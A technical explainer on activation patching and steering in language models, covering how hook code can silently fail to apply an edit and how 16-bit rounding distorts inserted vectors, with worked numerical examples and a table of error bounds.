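# Checking that an edited activation reaches the model, and how numerical precision affects activation patching

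## What activation patching changes in a model, and how the numbers are stored

Activation patching is a technique in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A researcher runs a language model on a piece of text, overwrites part of the model's internal state partway through the computation, and measures how the output changes. If overwriting one vector turns the answer "Rome" into "Paris", that vector carried information about which city to name. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for the technique, and causal mediation analysis as the general family.

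The inference holds only if the model computed with the vector the researcher intended, and two ordinary problems can prevent this. The code can write the vector to a place that no later step reads. And the 16-bit number formats in which people run large models can represent only some numbers, so a vector computed at higher precision changes slightly when it is converted. Both problems are easy to miss because the program still finishes and returns a plausible result.

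### The residual stream and the logits

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which carries information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector already at each position, and the running total there is called the residual stream. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for an interpretability library, defines it as the sum of every layer's output and the original embedding of the token and its position. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from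 Meta, has 80 blocks and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, so a prompt of 28 tokens produces 2,240 such vectors, counting one after each block.

After the last block, the model rescales the vector at each position and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score called a logit. The model's probabilities are the exponentials of the logits, each divided by the sum of all the exponentials, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. The TransformerLens tutorial gives GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, a sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The correct token, "Mary", gets a logit of 18.09, and the incorrect token, "John", gets 15.35. The logit difference, correct minus incorrect, is 2.74, and e^2.74 is about 15.5, which matches the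 ratio of the two probabilities, 70.07% and 4.54%.

### One patching run, from donor prompt to logit difference

Patching needs a donor run, which supplies an activation, and a recipient run, which receives it. (Heimersheim and Nanda call them source and destination.) *Attribution Patching*, a post about a faster approximation to the technique, uses a pair of prompts that differ in a single name, and the TransformerLens tutorial reports GPT-2 small's logit differences on nearly the same pair. With the tutorial's wording, the experiment goes like this:

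1. Run the model on the donor prompt, "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and save the residual stream at every layer and position. Mary minus John comes out at 3.337.
2. Run the model on the recipient prompt, in which Mary gives the bag. The right answer is now John, and Mary minus John is −3.202.
3. Run the recipient prompt again, but at one chosen layer and position overwrite the residual stream with the donor's vector.
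4. Read off Mary minus John at the end and compare it with −3.202.

Some of the results follow from the architecture alone. Patching the third name, the one just after the comma, before the first block turns the recipient run into the donor run, because that name was the only difference between the prompts. The logit difference rises by 6.539, to 3.337. Patching the last token after the last block produces the same change, because the next-word logits depend only on that vector. Sweeping the patch over the layers and positions in between shows roughly where the information about the repeated name is, and at what depth it has moved to the end of the sentence.

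Researchers often rescale the result so they can compare it across prompts. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), which patches a model for tabular data, takes the patched output minus the recipient output and divides it by the donor output minus the recipient output. A score of 0 means the patch left the output unchanged, and 1 means it brought the output to the donor's value. In the John and Mary example, a patch that brought the logit difference to exactly zero would score 3.202/6.539, or 0.49.

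*Activation Patching the Residual Stream* (2025), a notebook with code, runs the full sweep on Llama 3.3 70B. The donor prompt asks which of Brad Pitt, Isaac Newton and Michael Jackson shares a profession with Albert Einstein, and the recipient prompt replaces Albert Einstein with Taylor Swift. The logit of "Isaac" is 20.0625 in the donor run and 16.375 in the recipient run. Across the 2,240 patches, the score ranges from −0.25 to 1.11. It is high at the "Einstein" token in the early layers and at "Newton" and the comma after it in the middle layers. By layer 34, it is highest at the final token.

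That notebook uses "logit difference" to mean the gap between one answer's logit in two runs, whereas the term usually means the gap between two answers' logits within one run. Its score therefore cannot distinguish a patch that favours Isaac from one that raises the logits of all three names together. Before patching, the usual difference in the recipient run is 16.375 − 20.03125 = −3.65625, where 20.03125 is the logit for "Michael". Heimersheim and Nanda trust the two-answer difference most, partly because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out and partly because it is close to a linear function of the residual stream. They also warn that it can rise when a patch merely damages the model, because damage tends to lower the logit of whichever answer ranked highest. Checking each logit separately catches this.

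Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs it. The two tests can give different results.

### Copied vectors and constructed vectors

The runs above insert a vector recorded from the model, but many experiments insert one that the model never produced. Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a dataset. Projection removes the component of an activation h along a unit vector v, leaving h − (h·v)v. A sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network, approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A researcher can change one of the weights in this sum, recompute it and insert the result into the model.

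A steering vector is a direction that a researcher constructs and adds to an activation to change the model's behaviour. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes a common way to steer whether a model refuses a request. The researcher averages the residual stream over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and takes the difference, r. Adding r with strength α at every token position of a chosen layer changes each activation h to h + αr. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) instead adds αRv, where v has length 1 and R is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. In this version, α is the size of the added vector relative to the typical activation, which makes layers easier to compare.

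For any of these edits, the intended vector is the activation that the researcher computed and meant to insert. With steering that is the whole sum h + αr, not r alone. The written vector is the activation that the next computation actually receives. A vector copied from one run to another in the same number format consists entirely of numbers which that format can hold, so a correct copy is exact. A constructed vector almost never has this property. (Overwriting with zeros is an exception, since every format has an exact zero.)

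### Hooks

Researchers usually reach an activation through a hook, a function that a software library calls when a chosen module of the model, such as block 20, runs. In PyTorch, the Python library used for much of this work, a forward hook receives the module's input and output after the module finishes. The hook can save the output, which is how researchers record a donor run. It can also change numbers inside the output tensor (the array that holds the vectors for all positions) or return a new tensor to replace it. Hooks don't change the model's weights. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes its hooks as temporary functions that alter selected activations while a frozen model computes. The write-back is the step that puts the edited vector into the tensor that the next computation reads. In the Llama notebook, one line does this by assigning the recorded vector to one position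 of one layer's output. A line that edits a separate copy of that tensor looks much the same but doesn't affect the model's run.

### Three number formats

A computer stores a non-integer number much like scientific notation, but in base two. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits give a power of two, and the fraction bits give the digits after an implied leading 1, so an ordinary stored number has the form ±1.fraction × 2^exponent. The exponent bits therefore determine the range of sizes the format covers. *Avoiding breakdown in incomplete factorizations in low precision arithmetic* (2024) and *Mixed-precision explicit stabilized Runge-Kutta methods for single- and multi-scale differential equations* (2021) tabulate the same limits for the three formats that matter here. Both count the implied 1 as a digit, which is why such tables list bfloat16 as having 8 bits of precision although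 it stores only 7 fraction bits.

| | float32 | float16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, exponent, fraction bits | 1, 8, 23 | 1, 5, 10 | 1, 8, 7 |
| Smallest normal number | 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ | 6.10 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Largest finite number | 3.40 × 10³⁸ | 65,504 | 3.39 × 10³⁸ |
| Spacing between 1 and 2 | 2⁻²³ | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻⁷ |
| Spacing between 16 and 32 | 2⁻¹⁹ (about 0.000002) | 2⁻⁶ (0.015625) | 2⁻³ (0.125) |
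| Largest relative rounding error | 2⁻²⁴ (5.96 × 10⁻⁸) | 2⁻¹¹ (4.88 × 10⁻⁴) | 2⁻⁸ (3.91 × 10⁻³) |

The 16-bit formats float16 and bfloat16 save the same amount of memory, but float16 has finer steps and a narrower range. Bfloat16 is essentially a float32 with the last 16 fraction bits cut off, so it covers nearly the same range as float32 in much coarser steps.

The spacing is the gap between neighbouring representable numbers, also called a unit in the last place. It is constant between one power of two and the next, then doubles. With f fraction bits, the numbers from 2^e up to 2^(e+1) are 2^(e−f) apart. The Llama notebook ran its model in float16, and its output values 20.0625, 16.375 and 20.03125 are all multiples of 1/64, the float16 spacing between 16 and 32. A logit in that range can only change in steps of 1/64, so the normalised score changes in steps of about 0.004. The highest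 score in the sweep, 1.1144, is 263 of these steps.

### Rounding and casting

When a result falls between two representable numbers, the hardware rounds it to one of them. The standard rule, called "round to nearest, ties to even", chooses the closer number, or the one whose last fraction bit is 0 if the result is exactly halfway. Casting means converting a number from one format to another. Casting from float32 to either 16-bit format rounds the number, while casting from either 16-bit format to float32 is exact because float32 has enough fraction and exponent bits to represent every 16-bit value.

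Casting the Llama logits to bfloat16 rounds them to multiples of 0.125, the spacing at that size. The value 20.0625 lies exactly halfway between 20 (1.0100000 × 2⁴ in binary) and 20.125 (1.0100001 × 2⁴), and the tie rounds to 20 because its last binary digit is 0. The value 20.03125 is closer to 20 and also rounds to it. The third logit, 16.375, is already a bfloat16 number and doesn't change. The baseline gap between the donor and recipient runs shrinks from 3.6875 to 3.625, and two logits that used to differ are now equal. This example rounds only three finished logits, whereas a model that runs in bfloat16 rounds at every layer.

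Rounding to nearest moves a number by at most half the gap between adjacent representable numbers, or 2^(e−f−1). The number itself is at least 2^e, so the relative error is at most 2^−(f+1). This bound, called the unit roundoff, u, is 2⁻²⁴ for float32, 2⁻¹¹ for float16 and 2⁻⁸ for bfloat16. It also applies to arithmetic. In the standard model that *Reduced and Mixed-Precision Block Householder QR Factorization* (2026) sets out, the computed result of an operation equals the exact result times (1 + δ), with |δ| no larger than u. The bound applies only within the format's normal range. This limit matters in float16, where precision deteriorates below 6.10 × 10⁻⁵ and values of 65,520 or more round to infinity.

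The actual error is usually smaller than the bound. Its direction and its size relative to the gap between two neighbouring bfloat16 values depend on where the original value sits between them (*Where Rounding Happens Matters*, 2026). The errors don't always average out. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) notes that ties-to-even rounding avoids bias on random data, but that data with a particular distribution can repeatedly push the errors in one direction. The paper traces a collapse in GPT-2 training to such a bias.

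*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) edits individual neurons of medical language models in bfloat16. The edit is designed to preserve the sum of the absolute values of a weight vector. It would do so perfectly in exact arithmetic, but the study reports that in practice the sum is preserved only up to a relative error of order 2⁻⁸.

### Why a float32 vector goes into a 16-bit model

The model runs in 16 bits to save memory and time. Seventy billion weights take 280 gigabytes in float32 and 140 in either 16-bit format, and one H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory. The hardware table in *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations* (2026) lists the H100's peak rate in float16 as about twice its rate in float32. Qiu and Yao write that training usually does most of its computation in 16 bits and keeps a float32 master copy of the weights. They add that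 bfloat16 is the preferred format for large language models because its wide range keeps small values from being rounded to zero.

The vector is tiny next to the model, so storing it with extra bits takes little additional memory, and the arithmetic that produces it is the kind that loses the most accuracy in 16 bits. Averaging requires long sums, and a running total of ones kept in bfloat16 gets stuck at 256, because the next representable number is 258 and 257 rounds back to 256. Subtracting two similar averages is worse. The numbers 20.0625 and 20.03125 differ by 1/32, but both round to 20 in bfloat16, so their difference becomes zero.

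*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, shows how much rounding can distort activation differences. It computed a quantity based on such differences in bfloat16, then recomputed it from the same starting state with the block in float32. The float32 result was only 14–23% as large and pointed in a very different direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.15–0.24 between the two versions (1 would mean the same direction). The study estimates that 75–90% of the original measurement was rounding error. Comparisons between two conditions remained valid because the same rounding error appeared in both and cancelled. The study ran the block itself in float32, not just the subtraction. Subtracting 16-bit activations in float32 avoids adding new errors but cannot remove the rounding they already contain.

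A typical steering or ablation script ends up with a float32 vector and a bfloat16 model. When the script assigns the vector into the model's tensor, PyTorch casts it to bfloat16 without a warning.

### Did the edit arrive, and was it the intended vector?

An edit reaches the model only if the next computation reads the tensor that the code changed, at the layer and position the researcher intended. Otherwise, the experiment measured a different model, most likely the unedited one. This failure is especially troublesome when the result is "no effect", because the output would also stay the same if the edit had reached the model but the activation played no part in the behaviour.

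Even when an edit reaches the model, the vector written can differ from the intended one. A rounding error in every component may not affect the experiment, but rounding can also erase most of a very small edit. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports this problem in a control condition that should have changed nothing, where a hook took a component of the hidden state and wrote the same component back. The written state reached the model, but reassembling it introduced enough floating-point error to flip the model's choice of next token where the top two were nearly tied. The fix was to detect this case in the code and return the original tensor.

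## How an edit can fail to reach the next computation

According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* documentation, which describes a hook that covers every module, a forward hook can return either None or a modified output that replaces the original. If the hook has no return statement, it returns None, and PyTorch passes on the original output tensor, including any changes the hook made inside it. The same rule applies to the more common method, `register_forward_hook`, which attaches a hook to one module.

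According to an older edition of the PyTorch page, editing a module's input from a forward hook has no effect on the module's forward computation, because that computation has already run. An in-place edit can still affect later steps that use the same tensor. For example, a Llama block keeps a reference to its incoming tensor, normalises that tensor for the attention layer, and later adds the attention output to the original. If a forward hook on the normalisation step edits its input in place, it changes the original tensor used in that addition, but not the normalised tensor that attention receives.

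A researcher needs a forward pre-hook to change a module's input properly. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_pre_hook*, PyTorch runs this hook before the module's computation, and the hook can return a modified input, either as a tuple or as a single value that PyTorch wraps in a tuple. By default, neither forward hooks nor forward pre-hooks receive keyword arguments. Hugging Face Transformers, the library that supplies most open models' code, passes the hidden state to Llama's attention layer by keyword, so an ordinary pre-hook there receives an empty tuple. If the hook indexes into the tuple, it crashes, but if it first checks whether the tuple is empty, it skips the edit and the model runs without it.

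### A float32 copy that never goes back

In a Python hook, `output += v` changes the tensor that the model is about to use. `output = output + v` instead creates a new tensor and assigns it to the local name `output`, while the model still holds the old one. Unless the hook returns the new tensor, the edit is lost when the function ends.

Number formats make this mistake harder to spot, because the same line can edit the original in one model and a copy in another. This hook adds a float32 steering vector `v` at token position `pos`:

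```python
def add_vector(module, inputs, output):
    h = output.float()
    h[:, pos] += v
```

Suppose that one component of the activation is 16.375 and the matching component of `v` is 0.5. In a float32 model, the hook works:

1. `output.float()` has nothing to convert, so PyTorch returns the same tensor. `h` and `output` are two names for one block of memory.
2. The addition changes the component in that memory to 16.875.
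3. The hook returns None, PyTorch keeps `output`, and the next block reads 16.875.

In a bfloat16 model, `output.float()` allocates new memory for the wider numbers, and the addition writes 16.875 there. Because the hook returns None, PyTorch passes on the original tensor, in which the component is still 16.375. Printing `h` inside the hook would not reveal the failure, since it would show the edited value in both models.

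A researcher might develop the script on GPT-2 small in float32 and see the steering vector change the output. If they then run it on a 70-billion-parameter model in bfloat16, the edit never reaches the next computation and the output doesn't change. They could wrongly conclude that large models resist steering.

The corrected hook makes a copy on purpose, edits it, converts it back and returns it:

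```python
def add_vector(module, inputs, output):
    h = output.to(torch.float32, copy=True)
    h[:, pos] += v
    return h.to(output.dtype)
```

With `copy=True`, the hook edits a copy of the activation in every format. Without it, the hook would edit the original tensor when the activation is already in float32, and if a recording hook had earlier saved a reference to that tensor as the "clean" activation, the saved activation would change too. The final conversion can introduce a rounding error only at the edited position, because converting the other positions from bfloat16 to float32 and back leaves them unchanged.

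Some other operations also copy the tensor only in certain cases, so an in-place edit to the result may not reach the model. `output.cpu()` returns the same tensor when the model runs on the CPU and a copy when it runs on a GPU. Indexing with a slice, as in `x = output[:, 3:6]`, gives a view of the original memory, so a later `x += v` reaches the model. Indexing with a list, as in `x = output[:, [3, 5]]`, gives a copy, so the same line changes only the copy.

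### Silent casts, promotion and errors

PyTorch has different rules for mixing formats depending on the operation. Here `out` is a bfloat16 output tensor and `v` is a float32 vector:

| Operation | What PyTorch does | Consequence in a hook |
|---|---|---|
| `out[:, pos] = v` | Casts `v` to bfloat16 without a warning | The edit arrives, rounded |
| `out[:, pos] += v` | Adds, then casts the sum to bfloat16 | The edit arrives, rounded |
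| `out + v` | Creates a new float32 tensor | The hook must cast it back and return it |
| Matrix product of `v` with bfloat16 weights | Raises an error | The program stops |

PyTorch promotes the result to float32 when both operands are tensors with at least one dimension. Multiplying `out` by a Python number, such as a steering strength of 4.0, leaves it in bfloat16.

A hook that returns `out + v` without casting the sum back to bfloat16 usually causes an error one block after the edit. The residual stream leaves the edited block in float32, passes through the next normalisation step, and reaches a bfloat16 weight matrix, where PyTorch raises a type mismatch error.

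Autocast, PyTorch's automatic mixed-precision mode, removes even that warning by converting the inputs of matrix products as needed. The patched run then finishes with a float32 residual stream from the edited block onward, while the baseline run stays in bfloat16, so the two runs differ in precision as well as in the edit. Even a steering vector of all zeros could change the output slightly, and a researcher looking for small effects could mistake that change for an effect of the edit.

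Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, avoids both problems when patching Qwen3 models in bfloat16. The hook converts the recorded activation to the model's format, moves it to the model's device, and assigns it into a slice of the output. The conversion loses no precision because the recorded activation came from the same bfloat16 model.

### Tuples that became tensors

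Decoder layers in Transformers used to return a tuple whose first item was the hidden-state tensor, with dimensions for batch, token position and width. Hook code therefore read the tensor from `output[0]`. In newer versions, many models' decoder layers return the tensor directly, so `output[0]` selects only the first prompt in the batch.

A summary of *nnterp*, a library that gives different models a common set of module names, dates the change to Transformers 4.54 for Llama and Qwen and says that it silently broke many interpretability experiments. That release also cut the standard Llama modelling files to about 500 lines, according to the release notes reproduced in *pypi transformers 4.54.0*. sbhavani (2026), in *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57*, a code change for an NVIDIA example, places the break in 4.57 instead, but that may only be when somebody ran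 the example against a new release. Checking the type of the output at run time is safer than relying on either version number.

The NVIDIA example had the opposite mismatch. Its custom layer still returned a one-item tuple to a model loop that now needed a tensor, so the program crashed. Old hook code that reads a new tensor often doesn't crash, because indexing a tensor with 0 is valid.

The result depends on how the rest of the line is written. For example, `output[0][:] += v` is meant to steer every token of every prompt. With one prompt per batch, it does the same thing before and after the change, so a quick test passes. With eight prompts per batch, it steers only the first after the change. If the full edit would have raised each prompt's logit difference by 6.539, as in the John and Mary example, the batch average rises by only 0.82. The effect appears to be real but weak, and it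 shrinks as the batch gets larger.

Zeroing a token is worse. If `output` is a tuple, `output[0][:, 5] = 0` zeros the vector at token position 5 in every prompt. If `output` is a tensor, the same line zeros component 5 at every position of the first prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, that leaves 8,191 of the 8,192 components at each position unchanged, so a researcher would likely conclude that token 5 doesn't matter. Writing `output[0][:, 5, :] = 0` would have raised an error, because `output[0]` has only two dimensions when `output` is a tensor.

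A single model can also use both conventions. According to the project page for nnsight, another library for reading and editing activations, a GPT-2 block outputs a plain tensor, while modules such as attention return a tuple. A general-purpose hook therefore has to check which form it received, edit the right tensor, and return the result in the same form, keeping any other items in the tuple.

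### A residual stream held in two tensors

A tensor called `hidden_states` may not contain the residual stream. *VERS* (2026), which steers reasoning models inside the serving engine vLLM, explains that vLLM keeps the hidden state and the residual as separate tensors. In vLLM's Llama-style blocks, the hidden state is the latest MLP output, m, and the residual is everything accumulated before it, r. The engine adds them during normalisation at the start of the next block. The full residual stream is r + m, and the hook in *VERS* edits that sum.

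Whether a simpler hook would work depends on the type of edit. Adding a steering vector v to m alone gives r + m + v, as intended, but this success is misleading because other edits to the same tensor fail. If the researcher overwrites m with d, a complete residual stream from a donor run, the next block receives r + d, a mixture of the two runs. The score could easily fall between 0 and 1 and be mistaken for partial recovery. Projecting a direction out of m leaves that direction's component in r. A researcher who tries to remove "the refusal direction" this way and still gets refusals might conclude that the direction was unimportant.

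If the code both records and overwrites only m, it patches one MLP's contribution instead of the whole residual stream. This is a valid experiment on that MLP, but labelling the plot "residual stream" makes the stream seem to hold little of the answer at any single layer.

An edit can also fail in mixture-of-experts models, which split each MLP into several smaller networks (experts) and run only some of them for each token. An edit to one expert's output would reach only the tokens sent to that expert, scaled by the weight the model gave that expert. The *VERS* hook runs after the model has combined the experts' outputs.

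### Hooks that never run

PyTorch runs a module's hooks only when other code calls that module, so a hook never runs if the code calls the module's parts directly. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports this problem in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One such model, the 450-million-parameter SmolVLA, runs its language model and its action network layer by layer in an interleaved loop. The loop calls the attention and MLP modules inside each layer but not the `DecoderLayer` wrapper around them. An edit made by a hook on the wrapper would therefore leave the robot's movements unchanged, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that no layer of SmolVLA mattered to the task.

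Grant and colleagues moved the SmolVLA hooks to the MLP inside each layer, which lets the edits reach the next computation but also makes them smaller. In the other models, the hooks replace a layer's full output, including everything earlier layers contributed. In SmolVLA, they replace only one MLP's addition to the stream, a difference noted in an appendix to the paper. Zeroing any single layer of X-VLA, another of the models, reduces task success to 0% on all four test suites. Zeroing a SmolVLA action layer leaves average success at 71.0% on one suite, compared with 74.8% without the edit. These results don't show that SmolVLA is more robust, because deleting the whole stream is a much harsher test than deleting one addition to it.

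The same doubt applies to the paper's main comparison. Injecting activations from one task into another made the model π0.5 follow the injected task's movements 99.6% of the time, and SmolVLA 52.1% of the time. The abstract attributes the lower rate to SmolVLA's interleaved design, but the smaller edit to SmolVLA could also explain it. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

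To confirm that the hooks took effect in the model, the study ran edits designed to change nothing and found a cosine similarity of 1.0 between hooked and unhooked baselines. This rules out accidental damage, but a hook that never ran would also give a similarity of 1.0, so the check also needs an edit that should change the output.

The same paper also tested ACT, a small robot policy with no language input. Injecting activations from one task into another left its actions identical to the last bit. Grant and colleagues sensibly treat this as no effect at that hook and draw no cross-task conclusion from ACT. But exact equality is suspicious, because if any later computation had read a different vector, some trailing digit would probably have changed. Either nothing downstream used the edited tensor, or the two tasks already had the same activation there.

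Speed optimizations in serving engines can disable hooks. vLLM normally records a model's GPU operations once, as a CUDA graph, and then replays the recording without running the Python code. An ordinary hook is Python code, so the replay leaves it out. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), a plug-in for reading and editing activations in vLLM, notes that PyTorch forward hooks run only in eager mode, in which Python issues each operation as the model runs. A hook that works in eager mode can therefore stop having any effect when someone changes a performance setting. By default, the plug-in instead builds its steering operation into the graph.

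A hook can run without editing anything. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) steers a driving model by adding a number to selected columns of its attention mask, the tensor that controls which tokens can attend to which. If the mask is missing or has an unexpected shape, the hook logs a skip and returns the inputs unchanged. The model keeps running, but an average over all forward passes could then include many that the hook never edited. The study therefore records the inference phase and whether a mask is present at every hook call, and uses the term "exposure" for the set of passes that the hook changed. Without that record, the average could not distinguish a strong effect in a tenth of the passes from a weak effect in all of them.

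### The wrong source vector

An edit can also write the wrong vector to the right place. Transformers can return a list of hidden states, one for each depth, starting with the embedding as item 0, before any block has run. If the blocks are also numbered from zero, item 20 is the input to block 20, not its output. A script that records item 20 from the donor run and writes it to the output of block 20 therefore inserts a vector from one block too early. The results would look reasonable, but every peak would be shifted by one layer.

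*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) reports a more drastic misalignment. It appends either a correct or an incorrect one-token answer to each of 300 questions, then patches the residual stream from the correct run into the incorrect one, one layer at a time. A score of 1 means the correct answer's logit fully recovered. The average score was close to zero in LLaMA-2 13B. In StableLM-2 1.6B, it was around 1.0 at every layer, including the first, and 1.38 on control questions, where the obvious answer is also the right one.

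Marín attributes the StableLM-2 result, in which every layer appeared to hold the complete answer, to a bug. The code matched recorded states to layers correctly for Llama-style models, but StableLM-2 stores its blocks under a different name, and the code that handled this name misaligned the layer numbering. Each patch therefore inserted a state from near the end of the network, which already contained the answer. The paper excludes StableLM-2 from its causal conclusions. Its corrected code records and patches through the same pre-hook, so the two positions match automatically, but the paper leaves the rerun for later.

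The diagnosis is plausible, although the two arguments for it are weaker than the paper suggests. Marín writes that recovery can't legitimately exceed 1, but the Llama notebook's sweep reached 1.11 with nothing obviously wrong. Marín also writes that a valid patch can't recover the answer at the first layer. However, the correct and incorrect runs differ only in their final token, and earlier tokens can't attend to later ones, so the activations before the final token are the same in both runs. Copying the final token's residual stream from the correct run into the incorrect one at any layer, including the first, should therefore reproduce the correct run and give a score of exactly 1 for every question.

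A complete copy should score 1 at the first layer, so the warning signs there are the 1.38 and the standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.9, not a score near 1. The near-zero scores for LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, which the paper treats as cleanly interpretable, may also come from a faulty patch, unless the code patched a different position or read the logit from somewhere other than the description implies.

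In Senthil Kumar's Qwen3 experiment, the source vector may be almost identical to the one it replaces. Qwen3 can answer with or without a written reasoning trace, and the study uses instructions that the model follows in only one of these modes. It copies activations from the successful mode's prompt into the failing mode's prompt, then checks whether the new answer follows the instruction. The two prompts contain the same tokens, except that the version without reasoning ends with an empty thinking block. The hook copies activations only up to the length of the shorter prompt, so it covers only tokens that both prompts share. Both runs use the same weights, and neither can use later tokens when computing these activations, so the activations should be the same apart from small numerical differences.

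The patch should therefore do almost nothing, yet average restoration rates ranged from about 14% to 59%. The rates also barely depended on what the hook replaced. In the 4-billion-parameter model, patching attention, the MLP or the whole residual stream restored 40.0% of one group of failures in all three cases. Senthil Kumar interprets this similarity as a sign that information is distributed across the network. A simpler possibility is that tiny numerical differences changed the text the model generated, in answers of up to 4,096 tokens, and some of the new answers happened to pass. The paper doesn't test this, which could be done by replacing each activation with its own recorded value and counting the "restored" answers.

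Hooks can also interfere with one another. Marín found that asking Transformers 4.40 or later to return hidden states installs the library's own hooks on every layer, and that these could call the patching hooks in a loop. Sometimes Python stopped the loop with an error, but at other times the model returned NaN (an undefined number) without warning. Every comparison with NaN is false, so a success rate computed from such outputs drops to zero, and an average that skips undefined values uses fewer examples without reporting it. The fix was to turn off the automatic collection, install one patching hook at a time, and remove it even if the run crashes. Removing the hook also prevents another false null result, because a leftover hook would edit the next baseline run too and erase the difference between "patched" and "unpatched".

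### Keys and values computed before the edit

Attention works by comparing a query vector from the current token with key vectors from that token and earlier ones, then taking a weighted sum of the corresponding value vectors. During text generation, the model saves these keys and values in a cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole prompt for every new token. The first pass, called prefill, processes the prompt and fills the cache. Each later pass usually processes one token.

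If a hook edits the output of block 20 at the sixth token of a prompt during prefill, block 21 and all later blocks compute their keys and values from the edited stream, and every generated token can attend to them. The keys and values in block 20 and earlier should stay unchanged, because they are computed before the edit.

An edit to a prompt's sixth token will fail if a script, to save time, computes the prompt's cache once, then installs the hook and continues from there, because the saved keys and values predate the edit. The hook also receives a tensor with only one token position, so there is no sixth token to change. Writing to `output[:, 5]` raises an error, but writing to `output[:, 5:6]` succeeds without changing anything, because Python allows a slice to run past the end of a sequence and this one is empty. Engines that reuse a cached prompt prefix across requests can cause the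 same failure even when the researcher's script doesn't reuse a cache itself, because the steered request uses keys and values from an earlier, unsteered one.

A hook can also edit more activations than intended. One that writes to `output[:, -1]` changes the activation at the last prompt token during prefill, then at every generated token, because each is the last and only token in its own pass. The resulting text might be repetitive or broken, which could be mistaken for a strong effect of editing one prompt activation. Senthil Kumar prevents this by skipping the edit whenever the pass contains a single token.

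A Hugging Face forum thread, *Dual-Phase Softmax Steering on Llama-2 Residual Stream Yields Identical POPE Results*, shows how hard these failures are to diagnose from the outside. The poster was steering LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, to make it attend more to the image. On POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in an image, the steered answers matched the baseline exactly, even at several times the usual strength. The replies suggested that the edit had silently failed, that the keys were computed from an outdated copy of the sequence, that the cache format was mismatched, and that a hard-coded image position might select the wrong tokens. The poster later wrote that the advice had pinpointed the problem, but did not say which explanation was right.

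The posted code may also have skipped the edit, which it does without a message if it finds no cached keys under the argument names it checks. The code records each answer as "yes" or "no", and counts anything that contains neither word as "no". The logits could have changed a lot without changing any recorded answer, so you can't tell from identical scores whether the edit never reached the model or was too weak to change the answers. One reply suggested comparing the logits for "yes" and "no" directly, in a single pass with the cache turned off.

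## How rounding changes the vector that is written

An edit written to the right tensor is still rounded to that tensor's number format. This rounding can badly distort a small steering vector and leave some coordinates of the activation unchanged.

### Where no error arises

Copying an activation between two runs of the same bfloat16 model writes exactly the values that were read, even if the script stored them in float32 in between. Converting to float32 only adds sixteen zeros to the end of each number's fraction, and converting back to bfloat16 removes them.

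A float16 file also stores bfloat16 activations exactly if their absolute values lie between about 0.00001 and 65,504, because float16 has three more fraction bits. Larger values become infinite. Saving float16 activations as bfloat16 removes those three bits, which made two of the Llama logits equal.

The vector a hook records can differ from the one the model computed with. Inference engines such as vLLM can fuse several operations into one GPU program and keep the intermediate results in float32. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* describes a fused residual addition in which the normalisation step reads the unrounded sum, while the residual stream keeps a copy rounded to bfloat16. Without fusion, the model rounds the sum first, so both get the same vector. A hook that records the residual stream in a fused model saves the rounded copy. If writing that copy back makes the normalisation step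 read it, the output can change slightly even though the hook wrote back exactly what it recorded.

### A bound on the error in an added vector

Let h be the activation and v the vector that the script adds to it. The model's format rounds each coordinate of the sum, so by the standard model of rounding the written value is

(hᵢ + vᵢ)(1 + δᵢ), with |δᵢ| ≤ u,

where u is the format's largest relative rounding error. Subtracting hᵢ gives the realized displacement, vᵢ + δᵢ(hᵢ + vᵢ). The intended displacement was vᵢ, so the error is δᵢ(hᵢ + vᵢ), which is at most u|hᵢ + vᵢ|. Squaring these errors, adding them up and taking the root gives a bound for the whole vector:

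‖error‖ / ‖v‖ ≤ u · ‖h + v‖ / ‖v‖

The rounding error grows with the size of the whole activation, but the researcher cares about its size relative to v. A smaller edit therefore has a larger relative error. If v is 1% as long as h, then ‖h + v‖ is about 100 times ‖v‖, and the bound on the relative error is about 100u, which is 39% in bfloat16, 4.9% in float16 and 0.0006% in float32.

| Length of v relative to h | bfloat16, worst case | bfloat16, typical | float16, worst case | float32, worst case |
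|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.55% | 0.2% | 0.07% | 0.000008% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 1.6% | 0.49% | 0.00006% |
| 1% | 39% | 16% | 4.9% | 0.0006% |
| 0.1% | 100% | about 80% | 49% | 0.006% |

(The table takes v to be at right angles to h, which is nearly true of an unrelated direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.)

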